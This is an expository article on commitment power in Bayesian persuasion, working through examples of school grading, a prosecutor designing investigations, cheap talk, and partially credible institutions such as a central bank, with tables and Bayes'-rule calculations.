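# Commitment power in strategic information disclosure

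## Senders, receivers and what commitment means

In economics and game theory, strategic information disclosure is communication between a party that knows something and a party that has to act on it, when the two want somewhat different outcomes. The informed party might be a school that knows better than employers how able its students are, a drug company that knows its trial results before the regulator does, or a lender that advises a rejected applicant on what to change when only the lender knows how it scores people. The informed party chooses its messages to serve its own interests, and the audience knows this. Commitment power is the informed party's ability to bind itself, before it learns the facts, to a rule for turning what it learns into messages, with the audience knowing that the rule will hold.

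Economists began to build formal models of such communication in the early 1980s, and most of these models gave the informed party little power to commit. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead gave it full power to commit. The paper's leading example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) surveys the work that followed, on topics including bank stress tests, traffic-routing software, medical research and school grades.

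### A school and its grades

Grades are a convenient example because schools do blur them. *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2010) describes official MIT transcripts that show employers only full letter grades, although the internal record distinguishes a B+ from a B−. Stanford's business school graded its MBA students on a curve and let them decide whether to disclose their grades. The students withheld them from employers, following a norm nearly 40 years old.

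Suppose a school has 100 graduates, 40 strong and 60 ordinary, and marks each transcript either "distinction" or "pass". The school is the *sender*, which has the information and decides what to disclose. An employer is the *receiver*, who sees the message and then acts. The *state* is the fact the receiver does not know, here whether a particular student is strong. The employer's *prior* is her belief before she reads the transcript, a 40 percent chance that the student is strong. Her *posterior* is her belief after reading it. To calculate her posterior, she needs the school's *signaling policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. Here, the school gives a distinction to every strong student and to one in three ordinary students.

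The element of chance can come from basing grades partly on things unrelated to ability, such as attendance, as Kamenica points out. To an employer who cares only about ability, this is equivalent to assigning grades partly at random.

Bayes' rule now gives the employer's posterior after she reads "distinction":

P(strong | distinction) = (1 × 0.4) / (1 × 0.4 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3

Counting students gives the same answer. The school hands out 60 distinctions, 40 to strong students and 20 to ordinary ones, so two in three go to strong students. Only ordinary students get a pass, so the posterior after a pass is zero. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each message occurs, average to the prior: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.4. This holds for every policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show the converse, that any distribution of posteriors averaging to the prior can be produced by some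 policy.

### Why the receiver must know the policy

The figure of two in three came from the school's grading policy, not from the word "distinction". If the school graded differently, the same word on the same paper would support a different belief.

| Grading policy | Distinctions per 100 students | Chance that a student with a distinction is strong | Chance that a student with a pass is strong |
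|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctions for all strong students and nobody else | 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Distinctions for all strong students and a third of the ordinary ones | 60 | 67% | 0% |
| Distinctions for half of the strong students and nobody else | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Distinctions for everyone | 100 | 40% | no passes |

An employer who sees the transcript but does not know the policy cannot do this calculation. If she assumes the policy in the second row but the school gives everyone a distinction, she will put the probability at 67 percent when it should be 40 percent. In the standard model, the sender chooses the policy publicly, so the receiver knows what each message means.

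Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that recruiters learn how a school distributes its grades by seeing many applications from it, and that they know the mix of abilities at a large school fairly well if that mix changes little from year to year. They assume that schools can commit to a grading scheme but do not consider that assumption critical. They do consider it critical that employers know the distributions of both transcripts and abilities. Their model therefore excludes the case where a school fools employers by giving too many good grades.

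The sender does not need to know the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, give the example of a doctor who chooses a diagnostic test without knowing what is wrong with the patient. The doctor only has to choose how the test result depends on the patient's condition.

### What "commitment" bundles together

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, distinguish three assumptions behind the statement that a sender "commits to a policy". The first is that information gathering is public, so the receiver knows exactly what the sender set out to learn and how. The second is that the sender discloses all the results, and the third is that the sender cannot forge or misreport them.

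The school can break these commitments separately. Suppose strong students always earn a distinction in an exam and ordinary students earn one a third of the time. The school secretly lets everyone sit the exam twice and reports only the better result. Every reported result is genuine, but an ordinary student now has two independent chances and gets a distinction five times in nine. A student with a distinction is therefore strong with probability 6/11, about 55 percent, while the employer believes the probability is 67 percent. Public gathering and full disclosure have both failed. They tend to fail together, because a hidden resit gains the school nothing unless it can also omit the worse result. More crudely, the school can misreport results by printing "distinction" on every transcript, whatever happened in the exam. The probability that a student with a distinction is strong then falls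 back to 40 percent.

Theorists have built models that keep some of these assumptions and drop others:

- Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a variant of their own model in which the receiver knows what investigation the sender chose and the sender cannot lie about the result, but may keep some or all of it back.
- Arieli and Stewart keep only the ban on misreporting. Their sender runs some number of experiments that the receiver cannot observe, then shows whichever outcomes she likes.
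- Lyu and Suen (2022), in *Information Design in Cheap Talk*, keep only public gathering. The sender commits to an experiment in the open, sees the outcome alone, and can then say anything about it.

The commitment assumption does not require the sender to be able to discover the whole truth. No school, for example, measures ability perfectly. But the modeller can define the state as the best information the sender could obtain, and the policy then determines how much of that information reaches the receiver. Ostrovsky and Schwarz do this for schools, and note that their results still hold if "true ability" is replaced by the school's best estimate of it.

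### Before or after the sender learns the state

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender picks the policy and the receiver observes that choice before chance determines the state and the message. Bergemann and Morris treat this order as what distinguishes the model from those in which an informed party chooses a message after the state is known.

The order matters because a sender who already has information can reveal some of it by the choice of disclosure rule. Suppose a dean sees that this year's five graduates are weak and announces that the programme will no longer issue grades. Employers who know that she had already seen the results will infer something about the students from the announcement, even without grades. If she had announced the same policy before the students enrolled, employers could not have inferred anything about them from it. In *Informed Information Design*, Koessler and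 Skreta (2023) study a designer who, like the dean, already has private information when choosing the disclosure rule.

The standard model can still apply when the sender sees the state before committing. Kamenica argues that it makes no difference if a school observes each student's ability before choosing a grading policy, provided the policy is public and the student body is large. With thousands of students, the overall mix of abilities is predictable, so the choice of policy reveals nothing about it. With only five students, the mix is harder to predict, and the choice might reveal something about it.

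### Three standard models

Most of the theory starts from one of three models, which differ in what they assume about timing, withholding and lying.

*Cheap talk* is communication through costless, unverifiable messages that the sender chooses after learning the state. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard version, in which the sender knows a number, such as a quality score, and the receiver acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which range the number falls in. This resembles coarse grading, but the sender has not committed to a grading scheme in advance, so the ranges must be such that a sender who knows the number would not prefer to name a different range.

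In *verifiable disclosure*, the sender also knows the state before speaking, but the messages are evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) contrasts this with cheap talk, where the sender can lie without penalty. A sender with verifiable information can withhold it but cannot lie. For example, a seller can withhold an audited financial statement but cannot change its figures.

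*Bayesian persuasion* is communication in which the sender commits fully to a publicly known signaling policy.

| | Cheap talk | Verifiable disclosure | Bayesian persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the sender settle what to send? | After learning the state | After learning the state | Before learning the state |
| Does the receiver know what the sender looked into? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must the sender pass on whatever comes out? | No | No | Yes |
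| Can the sender misreport? | Yes | No | No |

The second row is the same throughout because, in the textbook versions of cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, the sender knows the state and the receiver knows that she does. The sender therefore has no information gathering to hide.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, fit all three models into a single game. The sender announces a policy, then learns the state and may privately write a replacement. With probability χ, the policy's *credibility*, the message comes from the announced policy, and otherwise from the replacement. If the sender may say anything, the game is cheap talk when χ = 0 and Bayesian persuasion when χ = 1. If false statements are banned and χ = 0, it is verifiable disclosure.

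Persuasion has no ban on false statements in this game, while Arieli and Stewart list the inability to misreport as part of commitment. The two accounts use different notions of a lie. Suppose a school announces a policy of giving distinctions to a third of its ordinary students. It is not misreporting when it gives an ordinary student a distinction under that policy, even if the word flatters him. It would be misreporting if the policy produced a pass and the school printed a distinction. Commitment forbids departures from the policy, but the sender can make the policy's labels as generous as it likes, because a receiver who knows the policy will discount them.

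When χ is below 1, the receiver still knows which policy the sender announced. Zhang and Li (2026) drop this assumption too in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*. They consider a recommendation platform that follows a binding policy in some cases and uses its discretion in others. The user sees neither the policy nor whether it applied in a given case.

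### Recommendations that a receiver will follow

A message can be almost anything, such as a letter grade, a lab report or a paragraph of prose. For most purposes, theorists replace the message with advice on what to do. This advice is an *incentive-compatible recommendation* if a receiver who knows the policy finds it best to follow the advice.

Suppose the employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student, loses 1 by hiring an ordinary one, and gets 0 if she hires nobody. Relabel "distinction" as "hire" and "pass" as "do not hire". Following the advice to hire is worth 0.4 × 1 × (+1) + 0.6 × 1/3 × (−1) = 0.2 per applicant to her, against 0 for ignoring it, so she follows it. Advice not to hire goes only to ordinary students, and she follows that as well. If the school recommended everyone, the same sum would be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and she would ignore it. In general, for each recommended action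 *a* and each alternative *b*, the policy has to satisfy

Σ prior(state) × policy(*a* | state) × [payoff(*a*, state) − payoff(*b*, state)] ≥ 0

with the sum running over all states. Bergemann and Morris call this condition obedience. They work it out for a firm that loses 1 by investing in bad times and gains *x*, a number between 0 and 1, by investing in good times, where the two are equally likely. The firm follows advice to invest only if the chance of getting that advice in bad times is at most *x* times the chance of getting it in good times. The policy's probabilities enter the condition linearly, so a computer can search for the sender's best policy by linear programming.

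Any disclosure policy can be recast as a set of recommended actions. Suppose the school issues grades A to D, and the employer hires only students with an A or a B. The school could instead replace A and B with "hire", and C and D with "do not hire". The employer's belief after "hire" is a weighted average of her beliefs after an A and after a B. Hiring was best at both of those beliefs, so it is best at the average. The same students get jobs, and neither side's payoff changes. The employer loses only detail she was not using. If she also set salaries by grade, the action would be "hire at this salary", and the school would need more labels. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general result, which is closely related to the revelation principle.

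With a single receiver, the recasting is valid given the usual convention that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. It can fail when several receivers respond to one another and the sender cannot count on them to settle on the behaviour it prefers. Bergemann and Morris also assume that there is only one sender, that it can choose any policy, that using information costs nothing, and that the setting is static.

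### Other names for the same things

Terminology varies across the literature. The sender is also called an information designer, a mediator or a principal. Kamenica counts at least six names for the signaling policy, including signal, experiment and information structure, and *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) adds "signaling scheme". "Signal" can mislead, since Kamenica and Gentzkow use it for the whole policy, while in ordinary speech it means a single message. Their "straightforward" signal is a policy made up of incentive-compatible recommendations. Fréchette and colleagues call credibility the "degree of commitment" and write it ρ. Arieli and Stewart use "transparent motives" for a sender with *state-independent preferences*, who cares only about what the receiver does. The "persuasion games" that Milgrom reviews in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) are models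 of verifiable disclosure, in which sellers give buyers verifiable information, rather than models of Bayesian persuasion.

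## Theory: what full commitment gains, and when it is worth nothing

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant who is either guilty or innocent. The judge gets 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whatever the truth, so his preferences are state-independent. Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The prosecutor designs an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

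Take 100 such defendants, 30 guilty and 70 innocent. If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits them all. If his investigation always establishes the truth, she convicts 30. He can do better with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and sometimes returns it for an innocent one. Let *q* be the probability of "guilty" when the defendant is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the judge's posterior after "guilty" is

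P(guilty | "guilty") = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

The probability of guilt after a "guilty" result is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*q* is at most 0.3, so *q* can be as high as 3/7. The probability of a conviction is 0.3 + 0.7*q*, which rises with *q*, so the prosecutor chooses *q* = 3/7 and the judge convicts 60 percent of the time. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the innocent, and it clears the other 40.

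The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants without being deceived. She knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. She still convicts after a "guilty" result because a conviction is then as likely to be right as an acquittal.

No other investigation gets the prosecutor more convictions. If his investigation cleared some guilty defendants, he could have it return "guilty" for them instead, which would add convictions and also make "guilty" more believable. If the judge strictly preferred to convict after "guilty", he could let the investigation implicate a few more innocent people without changing her verdict. His best policy therefore leaves her certain that the defendant is innocent when she acquits, and indifferent between the two verdicts when she convicts. The model assumes that an indifferent judge convicts,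 but this assumption matters little. With *q* at 0.42 instead of 3/7 (about 0.43), she strictly prefers to convict after "guilty", and the prosecutor still wins 59.4 percent of cases.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 defendants | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 0 | 30 | 70 |

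The judge is right 70 percent of the time with or without the prosecutor's report. In every 100 cases, the report replaces 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions. The judge counts the two errors equally, so the whole gain from communication goes to the prosecutor.

The same thing would happen to the employer in the school example. She gained 0.2 per applicant because the school gave distinctions to only a third of its ordinary students. A school that cared only about placements would give distinctions to two-thirds of them. The employer would then hire 80 graduates out of 100, half of them ordinary, and gain nothing on average.

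### The same prosecutor without commitment

Now suppose that no law binds the prosecutor. He learns whether the defendant is guilty and can then say whatever he likes without penalty, and the judge cannot check. Before the trial, he announces the policy that worked above. The announcement fails in the following steps.

1. Suppose the judge believes the announcement. She then convicts when she hears "guilty" and acquits when she hears "innocent".
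2. In 40 cases out of 100, the defendant is innocent and the policy tells the prosecutor to say "innocent". If he does, he gets 0. If he says "guilty", he gets 1. Having made the announcement changes neither number, so he says "guilty".
3. In the other 60 cases the policy already tells him to say "guilty". The judge therefore hears "guilty" every time.
4. The judge can work all this out in advance. A message that she hears in every case tells her nothing, and her posterior is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3, the same as her prior. She acquits.
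5. The belief in step 1 was therefore mistaken, and a judge who understands the prosecutor's incentives never holds it.

The prosecutor does no better if the judge convicts only some of the time after "guilty", or if the two use more messages. If two messages led to different chances of conviction, he would always send the one with the higher chance, whether the defendant was guilty or innocent. So all the messages he sends must carry the same chance of conviction. If that chance were above zero, the judge would have to believe after every message that guilt was at least 50 percent likely. This is impossible, because her posteriors must average to her prior of 0.3. The only equilibrium outcome, as Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, is that the judge ignores the prosecutor and always acquits.

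Without commitment, the prosecutor loses both the 30 convictions of innocent people and the 30 convictions he would have won by telling the truth and being believed. Even if he intends to say "guilty" only of the guilty, the judge cannot distinguish him from a prosecutor who says it of everyone. Half of his gain from commitment, 30 points out of 60, therefore comes from having the truth believed.

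Before the prosecutor learns the facts, he would choose to bind himself, since 60 convictions are better than none. Once he knows them, he would rather break that commitment in the 40 cases out of 100 where it requires him to say "innocent". But "guilty" persuades the judge only if she is confident that he will say "innocent" in those cases, even though this loses him convictions.

### Reading the gain off a graph

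With only two states, a graph is enough to find the best policy. The horizontal axis shows the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty, and the vertical axis shows the prosecutor's payoff at that belief. The graph is a single step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher.

A policy splits the prior into posteriors that average back to it, and the prosecutor's payoff is the average of the graph's heights at those posteriors, with the same weights. For a policy with two messages, this payoff is the height at the prior of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. For the fully revealing investigation, the line runs from the point at belief 0 to the point at belief 1, and its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.3. For the prosecutor's best investigation, the line runs from belief 0 to belief 0.5, and its height at the prior is 0.6. No line between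 two points on the graph is higher there.

Repeating this for every prior traces out the *concave closure*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. In the prosecutor's case, the curve equals 2μ for priors μ up to 0.5 and 1 for higher priors. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, the curve's height at the prior is the most a committed sender can get.

The drawing also yields the policy itself. The best line ends at posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and these average to 0.3 only if their weights are 0.4 and 0.6. Running Bayes' rule backwards gives

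P("guilty" | innocent) = (0.5 × 0.6) / 0.7 = 3/7

A committed sender gains from communicating wherever the closure lies above the graph. The prosecutor gains at any prior strictly between 0 and 0.5 because the judge would otherwise acquit, so disclosure can only change the verdict in his favor. A sender does best to disclose nothing if the graph is concave and everything if it is convex.

The gap between closure and graph measures the sender's gain from commitment over silence, but the value of commitment itself is his gain over what he could get by cheap talk. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, showed how to draw the cheap-talk payoff for senders with state-independent preferences. Such a sender always picks the message with the highest payoff, so all the messages he uses must give him the same payoff. He can therefore join two points on the graph only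 if they are at the same height, whereas a committed sender can also join points at different heights.

Allowing only flat lines gives a lower curve, the *quasiconcave envelope*, which only fills in dips in the graph. The value of commitment is the vertical distance between this curve and the concave closure. The prosecutor's step has no dips, so cheap talk gains him nothing and commitment is worth 0.6. Commitment would be worth 0.9 at a prior of 0.45 but nothing at 0.5, because the judge would then convict without further information.

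In Lipnowski and Ravid's example, the adviser's payoff dips when the decision-maker is unsure. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, reform 2 or neither. Exactly one reform is good, with equal odds for each, and the lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is the good one. The think tank knows which one is good, but its payoff is 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does. With no advice, neither passes. Honest advice is not an equilibrium, because the think tank would always recommend reform 2 if the lawmaker trusted it.

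Cheap talk can still help. Suppose the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever it is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. The recommendation leaves the lawmaker exactly 75 percent sure that reform 2 is good, which makes him indifferent, and he passes it half the time. Recommending reform 2 is then worth half of 2, or 1, to the think tank, the same as recommending reform 1. The recommendation of reform 2 is less informative than if the think tank made it only when reform 2 was good, but it is believable because the think tank gains nothing by departing from this pattern.

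With commitment, the think tank could do better with the same advice. The lawmaker would no longer have to turn down reform 2 half the time to keep the think tank honest, so he could pass it whenever the think tank recommended it. The think tank makes that recommendation two-thirds of the time, so its average payoff would rise from 1 to 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3.

### An upper limit on what communication can achieve

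Full commitment also leaves the sender at least as well off as any other form of communication. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this in a web appendix for a class of games that includes cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, reports that carry a larger penalty the further they are from the truth, and costly signals such as a degree.

The proof starts with any equilibrium of any of these games, which determines how often the receiver takes each action in each state. A committed sender can announce a policy that recommends each action exactly that often in each state. The receiver will follow these recommendations, just as the employer did when "hire" replaced the grades A and B. The committed sender therefore reproduces the original outcome without sending any costly messages, and may be able to do better.

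Because full commitment sets an upper limit on the sender's payoff, the model is useful even for studying senders whom nobody would trust to keep a promise. If the concave closure touches the graph at the prior, the sender cannot gain from lobbying, disclosure or signalling. If the closure is higher, the gap is the most he could gain from any of them. The limit applies only to the sender's payoff, since the judge would do much better with a fully revealing investigation than with the one the prosecutor prefers. It also assumes that the sender can influence the receiver only through information and not, for instance, by paying her.

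Several recent papers study how close senders with weaker commitment can come to this limit. Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback*, finds that the limit still holds when the exchange is repeated as the state changes, and that a patient sender with state-independent preferences can reach it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) gives conditions under which a sender who can run more experiments after the first does not reach the limit.

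### Commitment matters when the best policy randomizes

Some senders do not need commitment. A prosecutor who wanted exactly what the judge wants would tell her the truth and be believed, while one who wanted the exact opposite could not gain from any policy, binding or not. Kamenica and Lin study which senders need commitment in settings with finitely many states and actions.

Whether the prosecutor wants to randomize and whether he needs commitment both depend on whether he gains or loses from convicting an innocent defendant. Suppose we change his payoffs so that he gets 1 for convicting a guilty defendant, *x* for convicting an innocent one and 0 for any acquittal. If *x* is negative, a committed prosecutor chooses the fully revealing investigation, because convicting an innocent defendant would lower his payoff. Without commitment, he still has no reason to call an innocent defendant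 guilty, so the judge can believe him. If *x* is positive, a committed prosecutor again has the investigation return "guilty" for three innocent defendants in seven, and an uncommitted one is again tempted to say "guilty" every time.

Kamenica and Lin's main theorem generalizes this. Commitment is valuable if and only if the best policy under commitment has to randomize, sending different messages with positive probability in some state. The theorem holds *generically*, meaning that if the two parties' payoffs were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of an exception would be zero.

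One half of the theorem is that a sender whose best policy does not randomize does not need commitment. Suppose the best policy assigns a single message to each state. Such policies can produce only finitely many posteriors, and generically the receiver has a single best action at each of them, by some margin. If in some state the sender preferred the action that a different message brings, a committed sender could send that message in that state with a small enough probability that the receiver would still respond to both messages as before. The sender would then gain, which is impossible because the policy was already the best one. So the sender never wants to switch messages, even after seeing the state, and will follow the policy without commitment.

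Conversely, if cheap talk does as well as commitment, some best policy does not randomize. A sender without commitment mixes two messages in the same state only if he is indifferent between the actions they lead to. Generically, he is never indifferent between two actions in a given state, so both messages must lead to the same action and he can merge them. This leaves the possibility that the receiver mixes, as the lawmaker did. Kamenica and Lin rule it out by showing that a committed sender could generically do strictly better than in any equilibrium where the receiver mixes.

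With the theorem, an analyst can check whether commitment matters by solving the commitment problem with linear programming and seeing whether one of the best policies avoids randomizing. This avoids having to compute the sender's best cheap-talk payoff, which is NP-hard even to approximate, so no known method solves large cases quickly in general.

Commitment would still be valuable if randomization were banned. If the law required every investigation to be fully revealing or fully uninformative, a committed prosecutor would choose a revealing one and win 30 percent of his cases, compared with none without commitment. The value of commitment and the value of randomization can also differ greatly in size. If *x* is 0.01, randomizing raises the committed prosecutor's payoff only from 0.300 to 0.303, but losing commitment reduces it to zero. Kamenica and Lin also construct cases in which randomizing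 is worth a great deal and commitment very little.

The generic rule has exceptions. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart 2025) builds on a 2020 result by Elliot Lipnowski and shows that commitment has no value if small changes to the best policy cause only small changes in the best payoff it can bring. The original prosecutor fails this test because his conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero if *q* goes even slightly above 3/7. Lipnowski's version requires the sender's payoff to vary continuously with the receiver's beliefs, and Kamenica and Lin point out that this almost never holds when states and actions are finite.

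"No value" here also means no value compared with the best cheap-talk equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the sender's messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that a binding public policy removes the risk of ending up in that equilibrium. A sender might value commitment for that reason alone.

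### What this implies for grading

Kamenica and Lin apply their theorem to school grades, where irrelevant attributes such as attendance can again substitute for randomization. They call a grading scheme *fair* if it always gives the same grade to students who are alike in everything that matters to employers or to the school's placement goals, and *unfair* otherwise.

Under discretionary grading, the school gives whatever grades it likes, and each employer sees only her own applicant's grade. Alternatively, the school can commit to a public policy. Under full commitment, it fixes the entire grading scheme. It can also fix only the share of students who get each grade, as the University of Chicago Law School does, or cap the average grade, as the university's business school does at B+. If the school does better under any of these policies than under discretion, it must also do better under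 full commitment, and the theorem implies that its ideal scheme is unfair. If a fair scheme is ideal, the school loses nothing by leaving grading to discretion.

In this model, it matters that each student applies to a different employer, because a single employer who saw all the grades would notice if the school gave everyone a distinction. That would give the school some commitment power even without a formal policy.

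A grade cap is weaker evidence of unfairness than the theorem may suggest, because the theorem concerns the scheme the school would choose if it could commit fully. A school that can fix only the distribution of grades might still grade fairly within it, although Kamenica and Lin rule this out for one class of preferences. Schools also have reasons for caps that the model omits. Professors may give high grades to avoid complaints, and a cap restrains them. A cap may also help employers and schools agree on what a grade means.

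### How often commitment is worthless

Kamenica and Lin also show that commitment is worthless for at least 1/|A|^|A| of all possible preferences, where |A| is the number of actions the receiver can choose from. The share converges to this bound as the number of states grows, so with two actions and many states it is about a quarter.

The quarter comes from the case where the sender simply tells the receiver which action he wants. Suppose there are two actions, and the receiver knows that the sender asks for each one in exactly the states where he prefers it. If she finds it best to comply with both requests, the sender gets his favourite action in every state, and commitment cannot add anything. For payoffs drawn at random, she is as likely as not to prefer complying with each request, so she complies with both a quarter of the time. With |A| actions, complying with a given request is her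 best option with probability 1/|A|, and this must hold for all |A| requests. With few states, the sender may never want some of the actions, which leaves fewer requests for her to comply with and can push the share above the bound.

Kamenica and Lin present this as evidence that commitment is worthless often enough to matter. That is a fair reading for two actions, but the bound falls quickly, to 1 in 27 for three actions and 1 in 256 for four. With several actions and many states, commitment is therefore almost always worth something.

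These shares treat the payoffs for different actions and states as unrelated, so they don't estimate how often real senders could do without commitment. Kamenica and Lin say in their February 2025 draft that this treatment would be unreasonable if, for example, the actions were buying one apple and buying two, since anyone who likes one probably likes the other.

Commitment can be worthless even when the receiver is poorly informed. If the prior probability of guilt were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the judge would convict every defendant without any evidence. The prosecutor would already win every case, so he could not gain from commitment. The judge would learn nothing from him and would convict 30 innocent people out of every 100 defendants.

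## Theory: policies followed only with some probability

The prosecutor wins 60 percent of his cases with full commitment and none without it. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) study partial commitment in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. In their model, the sender relies on an institution, such as a laboratory or a central bank, to carry out the announced policy. The policy's credibility χ is the probability that the institution resists the sender's pressure. If it doesn't resist, the sender picks the message after seeing the state. The receiver knows χ but not whether the institution resisted. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego vary the same probability in their laboratory experiment.

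The sender in this model has state-independent preferences. She learns whether she can influence the institution's report only after announcing her policy, although Lipnowski and colleagues show that learning this earlier would not change her best possible payoff.

### The prosecutor and an unreliable laboratory

Suppose the prosecutor relies on a forensic laboratory and can dictate its report in a fraction 1 − χ of cases. In those cases he always dictates "guilty", since no other result can win a conviction. The judge expects this, so she trusts every "guilty" report a little less, including the ones he didn't dictate. To keep her convicting, he has to announce a policy that implicates fewer innocent people.

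Let *q* again be the probability that the announced policy returns "guilty" for an innocent defendant. An innocent defendant now gets a "guilty" report with probability χ*q* + (1 − χ), and a guilty one always gets it. The judge convicts as long as at least half of the "guilty" reports concern guilty people:

0.7 × [χ*q* + (1 − χ)] ≤ 0.3

The prosecutor wants as many "guilty" reports as she will tolerate, so he makes the two sides equal. Solving for *q* gives

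*q* = 1 − 4/(7χ)

This is the familiar 3/7 at χ = 1, 2/7 at χ = 0.8, and zero at χ = 4/7 (about 0.57). At zero, the announced policy is completely honest, so he cannot make it more honest. The table covers 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty and 70 innocent.

| Credibility χ | Innocent people called guilty by influenced reports | Innocent people called guilty under the announced policy | Innocent people cleared | Convictions |
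|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 23 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 9 | 40 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

In the last row, even an honest policy leaves 35 innocent people among the 65 with "guilty" reports. The judge's posterior after such a report is 46 percent, so she acquits everyone. More elaborate messages would not help. As in the case without commitment, all the messages that an influenced prosecutor uses must carry the same chance of conviction. Together they would cover at least 35 innocent people and at most 30 guilty ones, so at least one would fail to persuade the judge, which makes the chance of conviction zero for all of them.

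For any prior *p* below one half, the same calculation gives a threshold of (1 − 2*p*)/(1 − *p*). The laboratory needs a credibility of 18 percent if 45 percent of defendants are guilty, and 89 percent if 10 percent are guilty.

The judge gains nothing from the more honest policy, because the influenced reports exactly offset its benefit. She gives the right verdict 70 percent of the time in every row of the table.

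Zhang and Li generalize the calculation to many states and a receiver with two actions, where the sender always wants the same action. That action benefits the receiver in some states, which creates a surplus. Influenced reports use up part of it, and the sender can use the rest to induce the action in states where it harms her, starting with those that bring him the most per unit of harm. If the harm from influenced reports exceeds the surplus, he cannot persuade her at all. The prosecutor's remaining surplus is 0.3 − 0.7(1 − χ), which is negative when χ is below 4/7.

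### A central bank under pressure

A receiver with more than two actions can do better when she trusts the sender less. In Lipnowski and colleagues' leading example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible in her country. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0). Its profit depends on whether the economy is good or bad, and both are equally likely.

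| Investment | Firm's profit in a good economy | Firm's profit in a bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes a large investment if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, and none if it is at most 25 percent sure. In between, it makes a small one. With no information, it therefore makes the small investment of 1 and expects a profit of 1/4.

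The leader commissions a report from the central bank. Of 120 such countries, 60 would have good economies and 60 bad ones. If the bank is fully credible, her best policy is to give a favourable report to 45 of the good economies and 15 of the bad ones, and an unfavourable report to the rest. After a favourable report, the firm is 75 percent sure that the economy is good and invests 2. After an unfavourable one, it is 25 percent sure and, being indifferent, invests 1. Average investment is 3/2. The firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without a report.

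Suppose χ falls to 2/3. If the leader commissioned the same report and used her influence to make it favourable, the firm would be only 62.5 percent sure that the economy was good after a favourable report, and would not make a large investment. She does better by commissioning a fully revealing report. The bank gives in to her influence in 40 of the 120 countries, half of them with bad economies, and she makes all 40 reports favourable. Favourable reports then cover 60 good economies and 20 bad ones, so exactly 75 percent of them are for good economies. The other 40 countries, all with bad economies, get an unfavourable report and no investment. Average investment is 80 × 2/120 = 4/3, and the firm's average profit is (60 − 20)/120 = 1/3.

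If χ is even slightly below 2/3, too many bad economies receive favourable reports through influence, so no policy can bring about a large investment. The leader then cannot do better than disclosing nothing and receiving a small investment whether the economy is good or bad.

| Credibility χ | Average investment | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 to 1 | 3/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
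| 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |

When χ is between 2/3 and 3/4, average investment is 2χ and the firm's profit is 1 − χ, so the firm's profit rises as the bank's credibility falls. When χ is at least 3/4, the leader can offset her own influence completely, as the prosecutor did, by announcing a more informative policy. The firm then ends up with the same information as under full commitment.

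### Why a less trusted sender may disclose more

A fully trusted leader hides some bad news. She gives 15 good economies an unfavourable report so that the firm, unsure whether an unfavourable report means a bad economy, still makes a small investment after one. That investment loses money in the 45 bad economies that get the same report.

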